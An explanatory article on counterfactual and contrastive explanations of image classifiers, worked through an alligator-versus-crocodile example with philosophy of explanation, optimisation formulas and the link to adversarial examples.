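# Counterfactual explanations of image classifiers, and what makes "rounded snout, not pointed" a good or a misleading answer

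## The alligator and crocodile pair and the basic terms

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier shows how a picture would have to change for the classifier to assign it a different class. The explanation can be an edited picture or a sentence describing the edit. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this class rather than that one?" by citing what differs between the two. Both come from explainable artificial intelligence, the field concerned with making the outputs of trained models understandable to people. In practice they overlap, because people who see a picture before and after an edit can often describe the difference.

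In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) motivate these explanations by arguing that a person who asks for an explanation expects the answer to address the likely alternatives, whether or not the question names one. Their examples include a self-driving car that mistakes a fire hydrant for a stop sign and a surveillance system that selects a particular traveller for additional screening.

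Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "American alligator", and someone asks why it did not output "crocodile". The reply is that the snout is rounded, not pointed. This is roughly correct about the animals, but it may not describe what happened inside the classifier. To see why, it helps to know what a classifier computes.

### From picture to probabilities

An image classifier is a trained model that takes an image and gives a score to each class in a fixed list. The input is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers.

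Many classifiers are convolutional networks, which pass the image through successive layers of small filters. Goyal and colleagues divide such a network into two parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a coarser grid of cells, each containing a list of numbers that summarises one patch of the image. A decision network then uses the whole grid to produce one output per class. One cell may cover the tip of the snout and another a clump of reeds, but the numbers have no labels such as "snout width".

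The raw score for a class is its logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a standard formula called the softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k))

Here z(c) is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over every class k on the list. Suppose the list has only three classes, and a photograph gets a logit of 9 for alligator, 7 for crocodile and 4 for lizard. The exponentials are about 8,103, 1,097 and 55, so the probabilities are about 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%.

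The ratio between any two of these probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. The alligator logit is 2 higher than the crocodile logit, so alligator is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable. If a feature such as scaly skin raises both logits by the same large amount, it can matter a great deal to the answer "alligator" without affecting the choice between alligator and crocodile.

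The formula also makes the probabilities of the listed classes add up to one, so a classifier with one class for alligators and one for crocodiles cannot output "some other crocodilian".

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until the network usually labels the training photographs correctly. Each label gives the animal's name but not the features the network should use to identify it. If snouts and riverbanks separate the alligators from the crocodiles equally well in these photographs, the network may come to depend on either, and its accuracy on similar photographs will not reveal which.

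The pair can be tested on real classifiers because ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train and compare many of them, has a class for each animal. In *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) arranged twenty ImageNet classes into ten look-alike pairs, including "african crocodile" and "american alligator". They were studying vision-language models, which take both an image and text as input, and they included short descriptions of the classes in the text. Their contrastive wording gives the crocodile a narrow V-shaped snout with teeth showing when the mouth is closed, and the alligator a broad U-shaped snout with hidden teeth. Because the researchers wrote these descriptions themselves, they are not evidence that a model, let alone an ordinary ImageNet classifier, separates the two classes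 by their snouts.

### How the animals differ

The descriptions follow the usual zoological rules of thumb. Alligators have wide, U-shaped snouts, while crocodiles generally have longer, narrower heads and more V-shaped snouts.

The teeth are a second way to tell the two apart. An alligator's lower teeth fit into sockets in the upper jaw, so only the upper teeth show when the mouth is closed. A crocodile's lower teeth fit along the outside of the upper jaw, so both rows stay visible. The large fourth tooth of its lower jaw fits into a notch in the upper jaw and is visible from the side. When an animal is hard to identify, this tooth is a more reliable sign than the shape of the head.

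All these rules have exceptions, and the snout rule has some large ones. The mugger crocodile of Iran and the Indian subcontinent has the broadest snout of any living crocodile, only slightly longer than it is wide, and looks much like an alligator. Morelet's crocodile, from Mexico and Central America, also has a rather broad snout. Snout shape can also change with age. Young New Guinea crocodiles have narrow, V-shaped snouts that widen as they mature.

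ImageNet's "African crocodile" is the Nile crocodile, whose snout is about 1.6 to 2 times as long as it is broad at the front corners of the eyes. Zoologists consider this medium width for a crocodilian, and older animals' snouts can look distinctly broad. "Pointed" therefore overstates the contrast with an alligator's snout. "Narrower than an alligator's" would be more accurate.

A photograph may also hide the relevant anatomy. It is hard to judge how wide the snout is from the side, and hard to see from above how the teeth fit. If the animal is half under water, both may be hidden.

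The photograph also contains many other features that could separate the classes. Adult alligators are black or dark olive-brown, while adult Nile crocodiles are dark bronze with blackish markings, though mud can hide these colours. The settings also differ, since American alligators live in the south-eastern United States and Nile crocodiles live in Africa. Alligators and crocodiles share a wild habitat only in southern Florida, where the local crocodile is a different species from the Nile crocodile. If most of the alligator photographs in a training set show Florida or Louisiana wetland and most of the crocodile photographs show African riverbanks, the vegetation alone could separate a large share of them. A feature like this, which goes with a class in the training images without belonging to it, is a spurious cue. Finding out whether a given classifier depends on one requires testing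 that classifier.

### What a heat map leaves out

Saliency maps are a common way to look for the decisive part of a picture. They are heat maps of the regions that most influenced a classifier's score. One early version calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would shift the score for a class, then colours the pixels by the size of that shift. Grad-CAM, a widely used successor, works on the coarser grid inside the network. It measures how strongly each of the network's internal feature maps affects the logit of a class, adds the maps together weighted by those strengths, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

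If the map for "American alligator" highlights the snout, that counts against the suspicion that reeds or water produced the answer. But the same patch contains the snout's width and taper, the visible teeth, the skin texture and perhaps the waterline, and the map doesn't separate these properties. Grad-CAM maps can also be coarse. If the grid is seven cells by seven, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, and a small animal's whole snout may fit inside one or two cells.

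Both methods also discard information about direction. The pixel version keeps only the size of each effect, and Grad-CAM drops whatever would lower the score. Neither map shows what a crocodile's snout would look like in the same position.

A heat map may also fail to show why a classifier chose one class over another. Goyal and colleagues illustrate this with two seabirds, a Crested Auklet and a Red Faced Cormorant. A heat map for the auklet might mark its crown, slender neck and coloured beak, but the cormorant shares many of these regions. Their method picks out the beak, the part whose replacement would push the classifier towards "cormorant". Similarly, heat maps for "alligator" and "crocodile" could both highlight the snout of the same animal, and a person comparing them would learn little about the choice between the two classes.

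### The changed picture as an answer

A counterfactual image addresses these gaps by showing the alternative. Goyal and colleagues call the image being explained the query image, and define the task as finding how it could change so that the system would output a different, specified class. Here, the query image is the alligator photograph. The fact class is the classifier's answer, "American alligator", and the foil class is the alternative of interest, "African crocodile". A successful counterfactual might show the same animal on the same bank in the same light, but with a narrower snout, and the classifier would label it a crocodile.

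The edit has to be small to explain the classifier's decision. A photograph of a different crocodile on a different river would also get the crocodile label, but it would differ from the query image in too many ways to show which of them mattered. The website Machine Learning for Science illustrates this with a horse and a zebra. A useful counterfactual turns the horse's coat into black and white stripes and leaves the background alone, while an unrelated picture of a zebra would not help.

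People also have to be able to see what the edit changed. Goyal and colleagues warn that adjusting pixels directly to raise another class's score is unlikely to give interpretable results. It may produce an adversarial example, an image changed so slightly that people see no difference even though the classifier changes its answer. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey of explanation methods, treats adversarial examples and counterfactuals as the same kind of alteration, used in the first case to test a model's robustness and in the second to explain its decisions.

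For this reason, many methods use a generator, a model trained on a large collection of images to produce realistic ones. The generator keeps the edited animal looking like an animal, but it also learns correlations from its training photographs. If narrow snouts and visible teeth usually occur together in those photographs, it may expose the teeth whenever it narrows the snout. The classifier's answer may then flip because of the teeth, while a person looking at the picture attributes the change to the snout. Even when a realistic picture flips the answer, we still need to check which of its changes caused the flip.

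### Three claims inside one sentence

"It is an alligator because the snout is rounded, not pointed" can express three different claims: that alligators and crocodiles differ in the snout, that this classifier responds to the snout, and that this user is better off for being told this. Each can be true while another is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim that alligators have rounded snouts and crocodiles have pointed ones is about anatomy, so experiments on a classifier cannot support or undermine it. The claim holds well for American alligators compared with most crocodiles, less well for old Nile crocodiles, and fails for muggers.

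Testing the claim about the classifier requires an intervention. A researcher can narrow the snout in the query image, leave everything else unchanged and record the two logits. If alligator's lead over crocodile shrinks or reverses, the snout matters, at least in that photograph. If the lead changes only when the researcher replaces the reeds with sand, the explanation is false of the classifier, even if it is correct about the animals. Ben Baruch and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Roth and co-workers that adding random words to class names can improve classification about as much as adding real descriptions. An accurate description can therefore accompany a correct classification even when its meaning did not contribute to the result.

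The classifier can also depend too heavily on the snout. Such a classifier might label a mugger crocodile "alligator", and "because the snout is rounded" would then accurately explain a wrong answer. Explanations like this are among the more valuable ones because they show what caused the error and suggest which other animals will trigger it.

Whether a counterfactual explanation helps users depends on what they are trying to do. The snout rule is useful to someone learning to identify animals, even if the classifier that prompted it was responding to vegetation. Goyal and colleagues tested this kind of benefit with birds, and found that people learning to tell species apart did better when they had counterfactual explanations in addition to example photographs. This improvement in recognising birds doesn't show whether those people could have predicted the classifier's next mistake.

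An engineer deciding whether to install the classifier in a wildlife camera, by contrast, probably knows about snouts already. She needs to learn that the classifier will fail when a zoo keeps its alligators on sand, and a fluent sentence about snouts could lead her to stop looking for such failures.

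## What an answer to "why alligator rather than crocodile?" must contain

Many features of an alligator photograph help cause a classifier to choose the label "American alligator", but most of them don't help someone who expected "crocodile". Philosophers of science studied how to select which causes belong in an explanation before anyone applied the problem to image classifiers, and their work gives a rule for doing so.

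### The Difference Condition

The philosopher Peter Lipton held that we explain an event by citing its causes, but that not every cause will do. In *Making a Difference*, he gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization may blame the government's failure to store enough food. Both name real causes, but they answer different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why India had a famine when other countries did not.

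Lipton set out a rule for such questions, the Difference Condition, in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. Suppose Smith contracted paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones did not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, the syphilis explains the contrast. If Jones had it too, it is still a cause of Smith's illness, but it doesn't explain why Smith fell ill rather than Jones.

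Scaly skin, a long tail and a mouth full of teeth may all help a classifier label a photograph "alligator". An answer to "why alligator rather than crocodile?" should leave them out because the crocodile has them too, and include the broad, rounded snout, which the crocodile lacks.

This result depends on how finely we describe the features. The condition excludes "has teeth" but not "hides its lower teeth when the mouth is closed". Lipton lists the choice of description among the questions his account leaves open. The condition also requires a causal difference. The effect here is a classifier's output, so the snout belongs in the answer only if it changes the alligator logit relative to the crocodile logit.

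In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis had proposed a different rule for contrastive why-questions, which is to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. Lipton objects that this rule allows too many explanations. Smith's syphilis could never have caused Jones's paresis, so it satisfies the rule even when both men have syphilis. The same problem would arise with two photographs of equally broad-snouted animals, one labelled alligator and the other crocodile. The first animal's snout had no influence on the second photograph's label, so it would count as an explanation under Lewis's rule, although the snouts do not differ.

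Lipton compares his account to a controlled experiment, in which two cases share every plausible cause but one. He adds that the ideal experiment would compare Smith with paresis to the same Smith without it. Nobody can observe both, so Jones serves as a substitute. With a classifier, a researcher can come much closer to the ideal, because she can narrow the snout in the query image and compare the original photograph with the altered copy. A distractor image, meaning a real photograph of the foil class, is a substitute like Jones.

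Tim Miller, a computer scientist, restated Lipton's condition using structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the others. To intervene in such a model is to set one variable by hand and recalculate the variables that depend on it. In Miller's version, an explanation pairs the values that helped cause the fact with the different values of the same variables that would have helped cause the foil. It cannot include variables that have the same value in both cases.

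Crows and magpies both have beaks and wings, so these features cannot answer "why crow rather than magpie?", but the magpie's white plumage can. An answer to "why alligator rather than crocodile?" should likewise contrast the alligator's rounded snout with the crocodile's pointed one, because "rounded" alone describes only the alligator.

### Whether "rather than" adds anything

One objection is that "why P rather than Q?" means "why P and not Q?", so we can answer it by explaining P and then pointing out that P rules out Q. Lipton discusses a two-step account of this kind, which he links to the philosopher Temple. It seems to suit classifiers that output one class per photograph, because explaining why such a classifier output "alligator" already seems to explain why it did not output "crocodile".

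Lipton replies by changing the foil. Johnson beats Christie and Williams in a race at high altitude. Johnson and Williams both run especially well at altitude, but Christie does not. The altitude can explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. Yet Johnson's victory ruled out both rivals equally, so if ruling out the foil were enough, any explanation of why he won rather than Christie would also explain why he won rather than Williams.

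A defender of the objection could answer that "P and not Q" also changes when Q changes. The remaining disagreement is about how much an explanation has to supply. In the earlier example, the alligator logit was 9 and the crocodile logit was 7. A full account of "alligator and not crocodile" might have to explain both numbers, including everything that raised them together. The contrastive question holds those shared causes fixed, so we need to explain only the difference of 2, an advantage Lipton calls "sufficiency on the cheap."

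He also argues that a more complete explanation can still fail to explain the contrast. An account of why the mercury in a thermometer rose may assume that the glass stayed intact. It then explains why the mercury rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than broke the glass.

Philosophers have not settled the matter. Gijsbers finds that the basic arguments for each side end in an impasse, but argues that clarifying how contrastive questions relate to plain ones can reconcile the two positions. On either view, an explanation that covers only what raised the alligator logit is incomplete, because the crocodile logit matters too.

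### Comparing reasons and finding the smallest change

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse because one sentence can serve as both. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) uses formal logic to separate several versions of the question. Each class has a formula that is true of exactly the inputs in that class, with φ for the fact class and ψ for the foil class.

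Suppose there are two inputs, S in the fact class and S′ in the foil class. A contrastive explanation then consists of three formulas: θ for what distinguishes the fact, θ′ for what distinguishes the foil, and χ for what they share. They must satisfy two conditions:

S ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ φ ∧ ¬ψ

S′ ⊨ θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬φ ∧ ψ

The symbol ⊨ means "guarantees", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In the first line, the description of S guarantees θ and χ, which together guarantee that the input belongs to the fact class and not to the foil class. The second line does the same for S′ with the classes reversed. The three formulas must also be as short as possible in total. Among equally short solutions, the definition selects the one with the longest χ.

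This moves shared features out of the contrast without treating them as irrelevant. In one of the paper's examples, "cannot fly" does not distinguish a cat from a dog, so it stays out of θ and θ′, but it may still belong in χ because it distinguishes both from a crow. Scaly skin could play the same role for alligators and crocodiles.

Often there is only one input, and the foil is hypothetical. In that case, Geibinger and colleagues distinguish a search for the shortest reasons from a search for the smallest change. They illustrate the difference with a toy classifier that labels any bird with a beak pouch a pelican. To count as a seagull, a bird must have no pouch, be under a metre in size, and have either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. Their example bird is large and has a pouch, a white body and webbed feet, but no grey wing.

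The smallest change that would make this bird a seagull is to remove its pouch and shrink it, which takes two alterations. Searching for the shortest reasons gives a different answer. The bird is a pelican because it has a pouch, and it would be a seagull if it had no pouch, were small and had a grey wing. That answer mentions four features, counting the pouch twice, while one that kept the white body and webbed feet would mention five. But the shorter answer takes three alterations, one more than necessary, because it also changes the wing to grey.

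A counterfactual image of the alligator shows what would have to change for the classifier to label it a crocodile. A contrastive sentence compares the reasons for the two labels, and it may include a crocodile feature that the smallest edit needed to change the label would never add.

Other researchers distinguish contrastive from counterfactual explanations differently. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* uses "contrastive" as an umbrella term that includes counterfactuals. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, use it for a set of features that must all change, with everything else fixed, before the class changes. They prove that every explanation of this kind is also a counterfactual explanation, and that the two are the same when the explanation names a single feature.

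When a classifier uses several features, a counterfactual can name more changes than necessary. Suppose that either narrowing the snout or exposing the lower teeth would be enough to change "alligator" to "crocodile". "With a narrower snout and visible lower teeth, it would have been a crocodile" may then be true, but it fails Liu and Lorini's definition because either change alone would be enough.

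If a classifier has only two classes, contrastive and counterfactual explanations are nearly the same. It labels every image either alligator or crocodile, so any change that removes the first label produces the second. Geibinger and colleagues prove that the smallest change is then also a contrastive explanation with as few features as possible, in the older sense that Liu and Lorini use. The two kinds of explanation still differ because the shortest reasons can include a feature that the smallest change does not alter, as with the grey wing.

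When a classifier has many classes, changing its answer doesn't necessarily change it to "crocodile". Liu and Lorini's definition requires only that the class change, so the smallest edit to an alligator photograph might change the answer to "lizard". This shows how the classifier could stop answering "alligator", but it doesn't tell someone who asked about crocodiles why the answer wasn't "crocodile".

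### Changing the foil

The answer depends on the foil, even when the photograph and classifier stay the same. Suppose a classifier has classes for alligator, crocodile, lizard and floating log, and each logit is a sum of contributions from four features. The numbers below are invented, and real networks combine features in more complicated ways.

| Feature in the photograph | Alligator | Crocodile | Lizard | Floating log |
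|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scaly skin | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Bony plates along the back | 3 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Visible eyes | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Rounded snout | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Logit** | **9** | **7** | **4** | **1** |

The snout supplies alligator's entire lead of 2 over "crocodile". It contributes nothing to the lead of 5 over "lizard", because it raises both logits by the same amount, and the bony plates supply that whole lead. In the comparison with "floating log", the skin and eyes contribute 3 each and the plates contribute 2. The snout again contributes nothing, since this classifier responds to the rounded end of a log in the same way.

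"Rounded snout" is therefore the right answer only when the foil is "crocodile". The skin and plates contribute more to the alligator logit, so an explanation of that logit alone would put them first, although neither affects the choice between alligator and crocodile.

The same idea works for text classifiers. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) presents a method for finding which label a feature supports and against which alternative. For example, if a classifier labels a short biography "dentist", the title "Dr." could help separate a dentist from an accountant but would do little to separate a dentist from a surgeon.

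Lipton says that foils work by "focussing and fixing". A foil focuses the question on one of the many ways in which the event might not have happened, and it holds fixed whatever the fact and foil have in common. If a car is belching black smoke, many causes of the smoke also cause the engine to run, so removing one of them might only stop the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to identify the fault that needs repair.

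### Choosing the foil

People do not always name the alternative they have in mind, so an explanation system may have to choose one. It could use the classifier's runner-up, the most similar class or the class the user expected. For a clear photograph of an alligator, all three might be "crocodile". If the animal is mostly under water, the runner-up might be "floating log", the most similar class "crocodile" and the class the user expected "lizard".

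The runner-up is easy to find because it is the class with the second-highest logit. Knowing which other answer the classifier came closest to giving helps an engineer look for likely errors. It may be less useful to a visitor. For example, if the runner-up is "log", the explanation could be that the animal has eyes, which doesn't help a visitor who never thought it was a log.

Comparing against the most similar class usually gives a more focused answer, because the two classes share more features and the explanation can leave those out. But which class is most similar depends on how similarity is measured. Zoological relationships, human judgements of appearance and the classifier's internal measurements may each pick a different class. The classifier may also give the most similar class a low logit, in which case the explanation concerns a class it was never close to predicting.

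The best foil is the class the user expected. Geibinger and colleagues note that people commonly ask contrastive questions when they did not get the outcome they expected. If the user does not state the expected class, the system has to ask or guess, and a wrong guess leads it to answer a question the user did not have. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) studied foils that anticipate the user's own choice. The classifier may also lack the expected class, in which case it cannot provide a comparison of logits, as when a user expected "caiman" and the classifier has no caiman class.

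When the user names a foil that the classifier recognises, the system should use it. Otherwise the answer should name the foil. For the classifier in the table, "because the snout is rounded" is correct when the foil is crocodile and wrong when it is lizard, and the user cannot tell from that sentence alone which foil is meant.

### Four tests for an answer

A good answer has to be true of the classifier, separate the two classes, point to something the user can see, and be short.

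A researcher can check whether the answer is true of the classifier by changing the named feature and seeing whether the score for crocodile, the foil, rises relative to the score for alligator. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* lists validity among the desirable properties of counterfactuals, meaning that the classifier assigns the counterfactual a different class. Here, the new class must also be crocodile, and the named feature must be what caused the change.

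Geibinger and colleagues distinguish strong and weak contrasts by how well they separate the fact class (here, alligators) from the foil class (crocodiles). Both are true of everything in the fact class, but a strong contrast is true of nothing in the foil class, while a weak one may be true of some of it, though not all. Among the animals themselves, a broad snout is at best a weak contrast, because mugger crocodiles have one too. It may still explain the label of a particular photograph if the classifier responds to it.

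The user must also be able to find the feature. The survey describes two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the colour made them similar when the model relied on the shape. Showing a crocodile beside the alligator can cause the same confusion, because the viewer has to guess which difference matters. Naming the snout helps only if the viewer can see it, and in some images it is under water.

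A short answer leaves out features that did not need to change, but it must keep every feature that did. Lipton leaves open how to handle several differences that work together or against each other. If the classifier's output would change to "crocodile" only after both the snout narrowed and the lower teeth became visible, mentioning the snout alone would misdescribe what it takes to change the output.

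"Rounded" alone doesn't separate alligators from crocodiles. Crocodile snouts can also have rounded tips, and snout width varies by degree, so the word gives the user no clear dividing line. Editing the snout may show that alligator's lead over crocodile in the classifier's scores shrinks as the snout narrows, but that supports only "rounder than", not a general division between round and pointed. A better answer would be: "This snout is rounder than the one in the edited picture, which the classifier labels a crocodile." The user can then compare the two snouts directly, provided the edit changed only the snout.

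## Searching for the smallest change that flips the prediction

An edited photograph can show why a classifier answered "alligator" rather than "crocodile". One way to find the edit is to write the requirements as a formula and have a computer search for the image that best meets them. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the formula that most later methods adapt. They were thinking more about loans than photographs, and wanted people affected by an automated decision to learn what would have changed it. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000.

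### The formula and how a computer solves it

The search looks for the image x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the query image, f(x′) is the classifier's score for the changed image, and y′ is the target score. For the alligator photograph, f could be the alligator logit minus the crocodile logit. A y′ of 0 then means a tie between the two classes, and a y′ slightly below 0 means "crocodile".

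The classification term, (f(x′) − y′)², shrinks as the score approaches the target. The distance term, d(x, x′), grows as the changed image becomes less like the query image, so it keeps the edit small and rules out an unrelated photograph of a crocodile.

The weight λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem for one value of λ, then raise λ and solve again until the score is near enough to the target. Other papers attach the weight to the distance term, so a large λ favours a small edit over a successful one. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) do this in the general formula they give in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*.

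The usual way to find x′ is gradient descent. The computer calculates the gradient, which lists how fast the total would rise if each input value increased slightly. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. Training a network works the same way, except that it adjusts the network's internal weights instead of the image.

Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser that could train the classifier seemed to work equally well for this search. The search can still settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but worse than some farther away, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other results can also serve as explanations, because they show different edits that would have changed the prediction.

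### One classifier, three explanations

Suppose a very simple classifier measures only two things: s, the breadth of the snout, and w, the share of the frame that is swamp. Its alligator-minus-crocodile logit is

z = 4(s − 0.6) + 2(w − 0.5)

A positive z means "alligator" and a negative z means "crocodile". In the query image, s = 0.8 and w = 0.7, so the snout contributes 0.8, the swamp contributes 0.4, and z = 1.2. A counterfactual has to lower z by more than 1.2 to flip the prediction to "crocodile".

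Euclidean distance, also called L2, is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The shortest line to the boundary ends at s = 0.56 and w = 0.58. It changes the snout twice as much as the swamp because the snout has twice the weight.

This example also shows why λ has to rise. If the target is 0 and d is the squared Euclidean distance, the search with λ = 0.05 stops halfway, at s = 0.68 and w = 0.64, where z is still 0.6. With λ = 1, z falls to about 0.06, and with λ = 10 it falls to about 0.006.

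Changing only the snout, to 0.5, or only the background, to 0.1, also reaches the boundary. Which change is smallest depends on how distance is measured. L1 distance adds up the absolute changes. Wachter and colleagues recommend a weighted L1 as a first choice. It divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies in the data. The last column below assumes a deviation of 0.05 for snout breadth and 0.30 for swamp.

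| Counterfactual | s | w | L2 | L1 | Weighted L1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Change both | 0.56 | 0.58 | **0.27** | 0.36 | 5.2 |
| Change only the snout | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | **0.30** | 6.0 |
| Change only the background | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **2.0** |

Each distance selects a different row. L2 spreads the change over both features, while plain L1 puts all of it on the snout, where each unit of change has the most effect. Weighted L1 selects the background, because swamp varies so much between photographs that even a large change counts as small.

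All three counterfactuals are true of this classifier, but the choice of distance determines which one the user sees. A user shown the snout explanation may conclude that the classifier has learned some anatomy, while a user shown the background explanation will probably stop trusting it.

Wachter and colleagues saw the same effect in real data. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, unweighted squared Euclidean distance gave a grade average of 8.4, far outside the normal range, and an exam score of 20.6. Weighted L1 distance left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

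They also warn that a counterfactual can leave a feature unchanged even if the prediction depends on it. A counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the prediction depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Likewise, the snout-only edit leaves the swamp at 0.7, although the swamp supplied a third of alligator's lead.

### Explaining by what is absent

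Sometimes the best answer cites something missing from the picture. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) borrow the term "pertinent negative" from medicine and criminology for a factor whose absence is necessary to the conclusion. If a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, the absence of sputum and chills points to flu rather than pneumonia, so sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives. For an alligator with its mouth closed, visible lower teeth would be a natural pertinent negative.

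Their method searches for a change δ to the query image x, but allows only additions. It minimises

c · F(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

F compares the score of the original class with the highest score among the other classes. It falls as the second score rises relative to the first, and stops falling once the second exceeds the first by a margin κ. The next two terms are the L1 size of the change δ and the square of its L2 size. The L1 term pushes most entries of δ to exactly zero, and the L2 term discourages a large change to any single entry.

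The last term uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits reconstructs digits well and other patterns badly, so a large gap between the changed image x + δ and its reconstruction suggests that the changed image is unlike a digit.

In one example, adding a short horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 3 would change the classifier's answer to 5, so the absence of that line is part of why the answer is 3. In another, a line turns a 4 into a 9, and the autoencoder term makes this line much more pronounced. Dhurandhar and colleagues also applied the method to a network that rates the fraud risk of invoices. Experts judged 45 explanations and accepted the pertinent negatives in 94.7% of cases. Adding the pertinent negatives changed the predicted class every time on all three of their datasets (digits, invoices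 and brain scans).

The method transfers less easily to wildlife photographs. The meaning of "adding" is clear for white strokes on a black background, where a pixel with a value of zero is empty. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common or median pixel value as empty, but none of their three datasets consisted of colour photographs. In the everyday sense, exposing an alligator's lower teeth adds something and narrowing its snout takes something away.

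F also allows the prediction to flip to any other class. For one medium-risk invoice, the smallest change flipped the prediction to "high risk" rather than "low risk". To explain why an image was classified as an alligator rather than a crocodile, a researcher would need a version of F that compares only those two classes.

### Why the search fails on pixels

Unlike the two-feature classifier, which received snout breadth and swamp as inputs, a real image classifier receives pixel values. The same search then tends to return an image that looks identical to the original.

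Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explain this with a linear classifier in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose the crocodile-minus-alligator logit is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record is 1/255, or about 0.004, which is too small to see.

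Now raise every value with a positive weight by one such step and lower every value with a negative weight by one step. Each value contributes only 0.01/255 to the logit, but all the contributions point the same way:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

The alligator photograph in the earlier three-class example had a lead of 2 over crocodile. Changing about a third of the pixel values by one step each, in the right direction, would erase that lead. Random steps of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the logit by only about 0.015. This is why ordinary camera noise can leave a classifier's answer unchanged, while a calculated change that is no larger can flip it.

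The search is working correctly when it returns such an image. The change reaches the target score and barely alters any pixel, so it is an excellent solution by the formula.

The changes may look meaningless even for a simple classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of its range in the most damaging direction raised the error rate to 99%, yet people could not readily see what the pattern of changes had to do with 3s and 7s.

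The calculation shows that a linear response to many inputs is enough to produce adversarial examples, but not that deep networks fail for this reason. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test of this explanation on trained networks, which are linear only within limited regions of the space of possible images. If the explanation is right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. In the test, they lay in different regions, and the networks were less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random direction.

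Using a different distance measure does not solve the problem either. Penalising the number of changed pixels rules out edits spread over the whole image, but Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, cite an experiment by Su and co-workers in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to produce at least one wrong answer. Goldwasser and Hooker add that this sparsity penalty excludes some simple and meaningful edits. A change in lighting, for instance, alters nearly every pixel.

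### Are counterfactuals and adversarial examples the same thing?

Wachter and colleagues described the smallest adversarial change as "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences. Research on adversarial examples mostly used distances that favour tiny changes to many inputs, but people can more easily follow a change to a few. They also thought that adversarial images fall slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a way the world could have been.

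Browne and Swift reject both distinctions. The one-pixel experiment shows that a sparse, visible change can still explain nothing. Adversarial images can also exist in the world, since researchers have printed them, photographed the prints with poor cameras and still fooled classifiers. They consider counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent, and attribute the difference to the meaning of the inputs. A loan applicant understands "income", but people learn little from the redness of one pixel. They conclude that explaining an image classifier requires finding meaningful quantities inside the network. In their invented example, a hidden unit responds to hubcaps, and a higher activation of that unit would have changed the prediction from "building" to "car".

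Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that the definitions do differ. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, but a counterfactual can be labelled correctly or incorrectly. In his example, a digit classifier that is always right can have no adversarial examples, but the search could still turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9, which would be a counterfactual.

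He adds a smaller difference. A counterfactual has to be as close to the original as possible, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. In simplified notation, his definitions are:

- x′ is a counterfactual to x if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and no other input with a different label is closer to x.
- x′ is an adversarial example to x if f(x′) ≠ f(x), d(x, x′) < ε, and f(x′) is not the true label of x′.

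Here f(x) is the label that the classifier gives, and ε is the largest distance allowed.

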